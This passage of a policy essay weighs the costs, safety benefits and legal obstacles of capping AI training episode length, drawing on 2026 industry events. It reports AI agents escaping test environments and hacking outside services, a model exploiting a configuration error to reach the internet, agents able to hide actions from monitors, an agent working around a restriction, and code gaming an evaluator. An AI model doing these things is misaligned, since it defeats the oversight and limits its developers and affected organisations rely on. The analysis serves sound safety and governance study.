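Several agents at first improved faster than this, but by the largest budgets all four were improving more slowly in the pooled results, so additional tokens would have been better used on fresh attempts. On a problem about packing shapes, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 reached this crossover at 38 million tokens. Three parallel sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, margins that imply win rates of about 82% and 89% in direct comparisons. Because the sessions did not build on one another, this result is better evidence about the limits of long sessions than about the limits of harnesses.

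Skilled people show the opposite pattern. In programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days, the leading contestants gained more from each doubling of their time than from the one before. Agents also attempted one of the contest problems. Their progress flattened within runs of up to 72 hours, and the ten best contestants eventually overtook them. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that people keep learning about a problem as they work on it, in a way that current agents don't.

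If current agents gain so little from very long sessions, developers should lose little today by being forbidden to train for them. But if longer training could teach a model to learn as the best contestants do, the cap would block a very valuable ability that no harness has yet provided. The contest results don't show whether longer training could do this, because no one varied how the agents were trained.

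### What developers report from projects lasting weeks

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes a simple harness that ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in a loop. Whenever an agent finished a task, the loop started a new session in a clean environment. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, so that no other agent would take it. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux, for just under $20,000. If all 16 agents worked without a break, an average session took 2.7 hours. A developer with a one-hour cap on training episodes might therefore need to split the work into smaller tasks, or need a model that can apply what it learned in those episodes to sessions nearly three times as long.

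Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because Claude would otherwise solve the wrong problem. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the agents could easily divide them up. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. He split up the work by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault was probably in how their compiler handled those files. This method required a finished compiler to compare against, which a company building something new wouldn't have.

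Translating a program has a similar advantage, since the old version defines what the new one should do. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, to the Rust programming language. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, four groups of 16 agents rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days, with two adversarial reviews before each commit. None of the new code compiled at first, and the agents then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours. A list of compiler errors is nearly ideal work for short sessions, because each error has a location and the compiler shows whether it has been fixed.

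Cursor has experimented with jobs whose pieces are less obvious. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents of equal rank, choosing their own tasks, avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes. Locks on shared tasks slowed 20 agents to the pace of two or three. The company then separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which finish them. After each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Agents organized this way wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week. In another run, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own code to a different framework, and the result still needed careful review.

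The choice of model still mattered. Lin found that GPT-5.2 stayed focused over long runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. A model trained under a tight cap on episode length might behave like Opus 4.5, as the browsing agent trained with a five-step limit did. The harness can easily start another session if it can tell that the work is unfinished, but that again requires a good test.

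### Which jobs resist splitting

Most of the successful projects had reliable tests that were easy to run, and their work was divided so that each session could ignore the others. Zhang and colleagues' tasks also all had automatic evaluators, and they say that tasks with vague goals or slow evaluation remain untested.

When feedback arrives late, the harness has nothing to check between sessions. A database design may pass every test now and become unworkable after six months of new features. Towards the end of Carlini's project, new features and fixes frequently broke existing functions. He couldn't get the agents to fix several remaining faults, including compiled code that ran less efficiently than GCC's with all optimizations off. Software developer Simon Willison, summarizing compiler expert Chris Lattner's review of the compiler, notes that automating implementation makes design and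 stewardship more important. Willison (2026) also lists rewriting and translation as work that AI is taking over, which fits the Bun project.

Changing goals cause a different problem. If the company decides partway through the job to support a second currency, modules that have already passed their tests may now be wrong, and someone has to work out which. Some constraints also apply across several pieces of the job. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, an agent broke a rule about order by deleting a backup before it had finished moving the data. An agent given only the instruction "remove old files" in its session can't know that the move has to finish first. A harness can enforce such a rule, but only if someone thought of it in advance.

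It is least clear whether short sessions are enough for deciding what to try next. The Advisor's assignments helped in every comparison Zhang and colleagues made, so short sessions with well-chosen evidence can do some of this. But the Advisor had a measured score for every past experiment, which a scientist choosing a research direction or a manager choosing a product usually lacks.

### Whether the safety benefit survives

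A harness gives people more places to inspect the agents' work. Zhang and colleagues point out that everything that persists is stored in the harness, where people can inspect it and restore an earlier version. No agent carries a plan or a malicious instruction forward in its own conversation. Meyerson and colleagues add that an agent with one narrow task needs to see and control very little, and that small models may be enough for most steps. Running several agents independently on each step should also make collusion harder.

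How much this helps depends on whether anyone reads the stored material. Almost 2,000 sessions and 100,000 lines of code are far more than one person will read, and Carlini is uneasy about programmers deploying software they have never verified. The stored material can also carry problems forward. Zhang and colleagues give the example of code that exploits a weakness in the evaluator. The harness would save that code as an improvement and build on it.

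A harness that starts repeated sessions can also recreate the persistence that worries supporters of a cap. Suppose a model trained on short episodes gives up after 20 minutes when a server refuses it access. The harness records what it tried and starts another session, which tries something else. After 40 sessions, the system has made as many attempts as a very persistent model would have. Unlike persistence trained into a model, these retries come from an instruction that an engineer can find and change to "stop after three failures and ask", although customers who pay for unattended work have a reason not to make that change.

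*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay from late 2024, argues that a model trained to imitate human text has little reason to plan ahead or deceive strategically, even when software chains many of its answers together. This defense of composed systems applies only if the model has had no "open-ended" reinforcement learning, the kind that makes it more capable by rewarding solutions to difficult problems. A training-horizon cap doesn't meet this condition, because a model trained on one-hour coding tasks has still had the training the essay warns about, only in shorter episodes. A supporter of the cap has to argue that learning to plan an hour ahead is much less dangerous than learning to plan a week ahead.

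One reader replied that people would turn any sufficiently smart model into an agent, since they would only need to prompt it to keep pursuing a goal. Another would rather reach a given level of capability with a weaker model and more visible reasoning and scaffolding, because more of the work then passes through text that people can monitor. The essay's author objected to taking the level of capability as given and thought the first priority should be staying below a dangerous level. This disagreement matters for a cap on episode length because a harness increases what the capped model can do. The cap may keep most of its benefit if the danger lies in the model's own goals, but it loses much of that benefit if the danger lies in what the whole system can accomplish.

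I find the first position more convincing for takeover by a scheming model and the second more convincing for ordinary harm.

A model whose goals don't extend beyond its own session has little reason to seize power for the sake of the project, even if the project lasts a month. But the project as a whole still pursues a distant objective, because that objective is in the planner's prompt. If a harness spends a month trying to get into other companies' servers, it does the same damage whatever the model's own goals are.

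Both positions also have to account for how the models that developers use were trained. OpenAI says that it trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several context windows, and the newer models in these harnesses may have been trained on even longer episodes. Such a model keeps whatever it learned from that training when it is run in short sessions. The small model in MAKER is the main exception, but it only had to follow instructions.

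For the same reason, the successes of current harnesses don't show that a capped model would do as well in them. To find out, a developer would have to compare capped and uncapped copies of a model, both with a harness and in a single session. If the harness closed most of the gap between the copies, the cap would reduce capability and revenue only slightly. But it would also do little to limit what agents can accomplish, so the safety case for it would depend almost entirely on its effect on the model's own goals and habits.

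## What happens to a developer that caps alone

A developer that adopts a training-horizon cap alone bears the full cost. Its competitors can keep selling agents trained on long episodes, and customers with overnight jobs can buy from them instead. Much of the benefit goes to others, because when an agent breaks into servers, they usually belong to a company that had no part in training it.

### The break-even

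On purely financial grounds, the developer should keep the cap as long as

V + S > R × x × m

V is what the developer saves each year by avoiding incidents, and S is what it saves on computing. R is its yearly revenue, x is the share of revenue it loses because of the cap, and m is the margin on that revenue, meaning the share of each dollar left after subtracting the costs the developer avoids when it loses the sale.

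If a hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $50 billion and loses 5% of it because of the cap, its revenue falls by $2.5 billion. At a 40% margin, it loses $1 billion a year in profit, so the cap has to be worth at least that much.

V depends on how likely incidents are. Suppose a serious one costs the developer $10 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and delays. If the cap saves nothing on computing, it has to lower the yearly chance of such an incident by 10 percentage points to break even, say from 15% to 5%. If it lowers the chance by only 2 points, it is worth $200 million a year, and the developer loses $800 million annually by keeping it.

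Capping episode length saves money on computing because long episodes are expensive, but the savings probably won't help the developer much. A developer worried about its competitors would spend them on more short tasks to win back some of the lost capability, and so would not keep the money.

V also includes only the costs the developer has to pay. If an agent does $10 billion of damage to strangers and the courts make the developer pay $1 billion, preventing that incident is worth ten times as much to the public as to the company. Edelman expected the company itself to bear much of the damage from a misaligned model, which would bring the two figures closer together.

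The loss would be smaller while computing capacity is scarce. If the hypothetical developer could sell half of the freed capacity to other customers at the same margin, it would lose only $500 million.

### When customers move all their work

The 5% covers only the long jobs. A company that signs up with a rival for overnight runs may decide to send its short jobs there too, since it then needs only one contract and one security review. Suppose the customers who buy the affected long jobs bring in 40% of the developer's revenue, 5 points from those jobs and 35 from everything else. If a fraction q of their other spending follows the long jobs, the share of revenue lost is

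x = 5% + q × 35%

The table shows what this does to the invented developer.

| Other spending that follows (q) | Revenue lost | Margin lost per year | Required cut in the yearly chance of a $10 billion incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.5 billion | $1.0 billion | 10 points |
| 10% | $4.3 billion | $1.7 billion | 17 points |
| 25% | $6.9 billion | $2.8 billion | 27.5 points |
| 50% | $11.3 billion | $4.5 billion | 45 points |
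| All of it | $20.0 billion | $8.0 billion | 80 points |

If even a tenth of the other spending follows, the loss rises by 70%. If half of it follows, the cap pays for itself only if the developer would otherwise face nearly a 50% chance of a $10 billion incident every year.

A few customers could determine what happens to a developer that caps episode length when its competitors don't. According to The Indian Express, two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. A developer that dependent on two customers would have to worry more about their opinion of its agents' overnight runs than about the average customer's.

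There is some evidence that customers split their work between suppliers. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* describes traffic on Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different AI models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers who choose a model for each job could move only their overnight runs, which suggests a low q. But the rise in open-weight models' share over four months also shows that work can move quickly when switching is easy. A bank that has spent months approving a supplier might keep all its work with that supplier at first, then later move all of it.

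The developer could try to keep its customers by cutting prices. A 5% cut on all $50 billion of sales would reduce its margin by $2.5 billion, because computing costs would stay the same. Losing 5% of sales would reduce the margin by only $1 billion. Prices are also falling without a cap. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

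### The pauses of 2026

No developer is known to have capped training episode length alone, so the closest evidence is five occasions in 2026 when Anthropic or OpenAI held back a model or a training run while its competitors continued.

| Step | Dates | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds its Mythos model from general release | February to June | About 4 months | Too dangerous for the public |
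| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for models it intends to deploy | Announced August 18 | 2 weeks | To secure its research environments and expand monitoring |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | Not stated | Unauthorized behaviour by the model |
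| Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next frontier model | November to January | At least 6 weeks | To improve security and alignment |

The August pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said it needed time to meet its new standards and so "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as quoted in Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Smaller training runs continued, while the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. At a briefing, OpenAI insisted that it was tightening its standards more generally and not simply reacting to the breach, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety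 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, also spoke there of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance.

V is supposed to measure incidents like this, but OpenAI has not put a dollar figure on this one. OpenAI says meeting the new security standards took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

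OpenAI began its September pause after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It then had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and repaired the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on October 1. OpenAI announced this only on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reported that agents inside OpenAI could have hidden hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

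Together, the August and September pauses lasted 25 days. If the length of job that models can complete doubles every four months, a developer that loses 13% of that length falls about 25 days behind. A cap with a mild effect on capability could therefore save as much time as it lost if it prevented both pauses. But it is doubtful that a cap would have prevented them, because exploiting a configuration error might take an agent only minutes, and OpenAI responded to the escapes with patches, tighter network restrictions and better monitoring, not with shorter training episodes.

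KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halted release of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. Halting a release gives up sales of a finished model, so it resembles a cap commercially more than an interrupted training run does.

### What happened to revenue and market position

OpenAI is private and doesn't publish quarterly accounts, so outsiders can't see how its pauses affected revenue. Its market position didn't obviously suffer at first. The newsletter writer thezvi judged that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, which included all of the August pause and nearly all of the September one. By late October, after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi considered Anthropic's Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. But Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on September 22, six days before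 OpenAI halted its own release, so it might have taken the lead anyway.

Anthropic's revenue shows how misleading such comparisons can be. It more than doubled in the second quarter, when the company was still withholding Mythos from general release, and grew by less than 50% in the third. This doesn't show that withholding its best model sped up growth, because prices, rival releases and the popularity of other models changed during the same months. Nobody can observe what revenue would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos in February. The effects of a training pause may also appear only months later, when the delayed model would have gone on sale.

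The stock market's reaction is no clearer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pretraining delay on November 30, and the shares closed 15.9% higher that day at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it, but still concludes that the market did not see the six-week delay as a cost. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the forced buying could have hidden a fall in price that the delay would otherwise have caused.

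### Why a standing cap would cost more than a pause

Customers hardly notice a training pause, because the models they already use keep working. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic's current models remain available during its delay. The company also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9. A cap, by contrast, would apply to the training of every new model. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before its filing came from models less than six months old. If that pattern holds, most of a developer's revenue would depend on capped models within about six months of the first capped release.

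OpenAI could also end its pause once it had repaired the flaws that its agents found. A developer that capped episode length to keep models from developing distant goals would have no such flaw to repair, so it would keep losing business until it found another way to control those goals or dropped the cap.

The delay may also grow with time. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data for nearly three months, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Tech Trenches, METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI. An 11-day pause interrupts this process briefly, but a cap that made the developer's agents worse at long research jobs would slow it for as long as the cap lasted, while competitors continued to speed up.

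Anthropic has adopted one standing restriction on its own. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, safety and security is exempt, and Amodei calls the rule an experiment. Even with four such models a year, Anthropic would do capability research without its newest model for only 56 days, and could use the previous one in the meantime. This delay is small and predictable, whereas a training-horizon cap costs a developer more as more customers ask for long jobs. The rule shows that a company will restrict itself permanently if it loses little by doing so, but not how much it would be willing to lose.

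### What Anthropic says about acting alone

Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to slow or stop development, whatever its competitors did, if it could not give sufficient assurance that the risks were under control. That could have set the company back much further than a cap on episode length. The third version of the policy, released on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment. It substituted nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry, according to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

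According to Memorandum, Anthropic would now pause only if it led the frontier and there was a material risk of catastrophe. If a developer applied a similar rule to a training-horizon cap and lost its lead because of the cap, it would no longer meet the condition for keeping the cap. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that in June the company made a slowdown depend on frontier competitors verifiably slowing down too.

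Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, TechCentral.ie reports. In an earlier draft, according to The Indian Express, the company said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. In thezvi's reading of the full filing, Anthropic won't pace the frontier on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI. Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly for legal protection, so the warning isn't evidence of how much the safety measures actually slow Anthropic down.

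Anthropic had nevertheless already slowed down a little when it filed. Tech Trenches found that the filing's risk factors mention a recent decision to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Together, these statements suggest that Anthropic is willing to lose weeks on its own but wants other developers to slow down too before it loses more.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends this record, saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also thinks restraint can spread. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. A developer that caps alone might therefore make up some of its commercial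 losses through better hiring, and other developers might adopt caps too. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that candidates may name whatever practice they think their new employer wants to hear about.

Amodei admits that this influence is stronger when Anthropic is ahead. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists complaints about the company from Nathan Calvin, one of its critics, including one about the remark "you can't do safety from second place". Someone who believes the remark has a reason to drop any cap that threatens first place, even if the cap works.

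### How much of a lead a cap would use up

Amodei called even six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Open-weight models may be closer still. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that they trail closed models in performance by about four months on average. A six-week delay is roughly a third of that gap. A cap that halved the length of job a model could complete would set a developer back four months at the faster rate of progress, which is the entire gap, and seven months at the slower rate.

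Epoch AI's figure measures general performance, while the delay from a cap concerns long jobs. An open-weight model might match a closed one on short questions and still fail during a fifteen-hour migration, in which case the capped developer would have more than four months. The average is also a poor guide for a developer that already trails the best closed models when it adopts the cap.

Still, the comparison suggests that customers could download an alternative to a severely capped model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro already costs half as much as Opus 5.5. Customers can also train an open-weight model further themselves, on episodes of any length. If they moved their long jobs to such a model, the developer would lose the revenue. Its cap would then protect people mainly from its own future models, because the agents doing those jobs would still come from uncapped training.

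### How a lone cap could last

A capped model might be a better product for some buyers. OpenAI's long-running internal model spent about an hour working around a restriction, and a hospital or a bank might pay for an agent that stops and asks instead. Most of Claude Code's turns last less than a minute, so many customers already work closely with their agents. If short training made agents less inclined to work around obstacles, x in the break-even formula could be close to zero or negative. But these buyers would be paying for the agent's behaviour rather than its training, and a competitor could train on week-long episodes and still sell them a product with a run-time limit and approval prompts.

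Liability would strengthen the case for a cap by making the developer pay for more of the harm its models do. Anthropic tells investors that it could face lawsuits over such harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Amodei wants AI companies to be responsible for harm when they fail to exercise reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Under that standard, a cap would help the developer in court if judges saw it as part of reasonable care. But they might accept secure test environments and monitoring instead, which reduce capability less. A company also can't pay more than it has, so a developer worth $200 billion has no more financial reason to avoid a $1 trillion catastrophe than a $200 billion one.

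An insurer could charge a capped developer less, and the saving would count towards V. But for the discount alone to pay for the invented developer's cap, it would have to reach $1 billion a year. An insurer would want claims data before offering a discount that large, and there are no claims from capped models to study.

A developer that caps training episode length alone could keep the cap longer if it started with a large lead. Amodei wrote in October that by holding Mythos back, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company could accept that loss because it was already ahead. But no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led for long, and a cap that sets its developer further back every year would eventually erase any lead.

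Anthropic's ownership structure could protect an unprofitable cap from shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose and the people it affects alongside its shareholders' financial interests. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the directors. If the founders wanted to keep a cap that cost $1 billion a year, ordinary shareholders would find it very hard to stop them. But the founders would have to want the cap, and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge nine months before it had any public shareholders.

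## Whether competitors could agree on a common cap

A training-horizon cap costs each developer much less if its competitors adopt it too. Customers with overnight jobs then can't find an uncapped agent elsewhere, so they have no reason to move their other work. The hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose at most the 5% of revenue that comes from the affected long jobs, compared with the 40% it could lose by capping alone. It would probably keep part of that 5%, because some customers would still buy the best agent available.

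But each developer would do better still if the others kept the cap while it secretly trained on long episodes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a general slowdown as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone gains if all cooperate, but each player gains more by defecting, whatever the others do.

### When secret violation pays

Players who meet only once have no selfish reason to cooperate. Developers compete for years, so they can respond when one of them breaks the cap. A developer that cares only about profit will keep to it if

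g × T < L × N

where g is the monthly gain from secretly training on long episodes, T is the number of months before the others find out, L is the monthly loss after exposure, and N is the number of months that loss lasts.

Suppose violating the cap brings in $100 million a month, and being caught costs $50 million a month for 24 months, or $1.2 billion in total. The cap holds only if detection takes less than 12 months. A developer caught after 9 months gains $900 million but loses $1.2 billion, while one caught after 15 months comes out $300 million ahead. The table shows how this 12-month limit changes with other invented figures.

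| Situation | Monthly gain | Monthly loss after exposure | Duration of the loss | Detection must take less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $100 million | $50 million | 24 months | 12 months |
| Demand for long jobs triples | $300 million | $50 million | 24 months | 4 months |
| Uncapped outsiders compete for the same customers | $150 million | $30 million | 24 months | 4.8 months |
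| A fine triples the loss | $100 million | $150 million | 24 months | 36 months |
| The cap is so long that it rarely matters | $5 million | $10 million | 24 months | 48 months |

The months count from when the violation starts to earn money, which is usually when the developer releases the model. If someone discovers the long episodes during training, the developer has paid for them without earning anything.

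A violator's loss after exposure depends on how the other developers respond. Their simplest response is to drop the cap too. The violator then loses whatever the shared cap was worth to it, such as fewer expensive incidents or less need to match competitors' spending on long training runs. A developer that never valued the cap loses only the temporary advantage it gained by exceeding it. To make such a developer comply, the others would need a separate penalty, such as a fine or exclusion from some contracts.

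Timing also favors the violator, because the gains come before the losses. If a developer values each month's money about 2% less than the previous month's, the longest detection time that still deters violation in the starting example falls from 12 months to just under 9. Detection also depends partly on luck. If the others have a 5% chance of noticing the violation in any given month, they take 20 months on average, and violation is profitable. They would need a monthly chance above about 8% to deter it.

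Responding to every suspicion would not solve this. If five developers all comply, but each has a 1% chance per month of wrongly appearing to break the cap, one of them would be falsely accused about once every 20 months. If each accusation ended the cap, it would collapse within a couple of years even though no one had broken it.

The condition also assumes that the violator will still care about its competitors' response later. A developer might believe that agents trained on long episodes would automate its research and put it permanently ahead. It would then not expect the 24 months of losses, so even fast detection might not deter it.

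### What developers have proposed and signed

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools for automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

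The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, and they proposed no limit on training length. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes personal comments in which several of them disagreed about what should follow. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

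Dario Amodei proposed a more definite plan on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, independent assessors with employee-like access, a continuing role inside the company.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

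Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. None of the steps explicitly covers episode length, though the second could include it. Holland & Knight, a law firm, reports that Amodei suggested coordinating on training compute, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. A cap on episode length is a rule about the structure of training runs, so this suggestion is the closest any of these initiatives comes to such a cap.

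In November, Amodei turned to legislation and outlined five principles. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists them as mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and safety standards that rise with a model's capability. The waiting period would keep a much more capable new model out of research on its successors for about 60 to 90 days. This would restrict how developers use a finished model, but not how long its training episodes can be.

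OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also been working on a standards body, which OpenAI confirmed on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The article compares the planned body to the American organization that oversees brokers and investment firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. No charter has become public.

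The working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. 李 summarizes its planned work, based on The Information's report, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. This list does not include training length, but if several developers each announced a cap, SAFA could presumably decide whether subagents count towards the limit and when a chain of sessions is one episode.

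On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes four commitments: strong internal controls, a team with the authority to carry them out, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee that team and review the auditor's reports. The controls include monitoring a model's capabilities during training, but neither Cato's account nor AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* describes any limit on how models are trained. AI Central, a commentary blog critical of the signatories, says the accord is 308 words long and contains no deadlines or penalties. It argues that frontier developers already did everything the accord requires.

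The accord may still matter for enforcement. Cato notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might punish companies that break public promises. A developer that publicly announced a cap and secretly exceeded it could face the same risk, which would increase L in the condition.

The most recent initiative, the Dumfries House Principles for AI, has even less to do with training. King Charles presented the principles at Buckingham Palace on December 4, with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others present. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a principle that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, and reports that the guidelines aren't designed to shape regulation.

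Developers have found it fairly easy to agree on principles, auditors and internal committees, none of which restricts what they can sell. These agreements are weak evidence that developers would accept a limit on training methods that make their agents more valuable.

### How antitrust law treats a joint cap

Developers willing to agree on a cap would still face a legal problem in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and plain agreements between competitors to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. They judge the rest under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

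An agreement to slow AI progress could count as an output restriction, because output includes a product's quality and pace of improvement as well as the quantity sold. The case for applying the rule of reason to a training-horizon cap is somewhat better, because the cap would resemble a technical safety standard more than a production quota. Developers could still sell as many tokens as they liked, set their own prices, choose when to release models, and compete to get the most from short episodes.

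Safety alone wouldn't be enough to justify a common cap. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Holland & Knight cites this case and thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save any agreement that a court considers a plain restriction of output.

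Developers could afford a shared cap because each would keep its customers, who could no longer buy a better long-running agent from anyone else. That same lack of alternatives makes the agreement legally dangerous, because a judge would probably count it as harm to customers.

Existing law offers only limited protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge certain joint research projects under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government and later lose a lawsuit, they owe only actual damages instead of the usual triple amount. This would help developers who jointly studied how episode length affects a model's goals. It probably wouldn't protect the cap itself, because the Act doesn't cover agreements that restrict the partners' separate research, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information. Holland & Knight calls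 the protection partial and recommends involving the government.

Some of these questions are already in court. Four people who subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for Northern California on September 18, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country, who they say will get less for their money if AI improves more slowly. They argue that competitors can't "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

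Much of the plaintiffs' evidence is public. They rely on the companies' own statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs say the coordination began in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary written by ChatGPT, says the alleged private meetings matter because similar behavior by competitors doesn't prove an agreement. It says the plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether subscribers have already suffered measurable harm.

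That weakness seems real, since the defendants have announced no common limit. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plan, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and November 18. No ruling in the case had become public by early December. A signed cap would give future plaintiffs much better evidence, because they could point to a written limit and to customers whose overnight jobs had failed as a result.

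Altman doesn't think developers have to wait for an exemption or new legislation before they start working on common safety requirements. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. Both are probably right about sharing test methods, reporting incidents and admitting evaluators, but neither argues that competitors may jointly stop training on long episodes. Amodei asked the government only for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, which might not cover a cap either.

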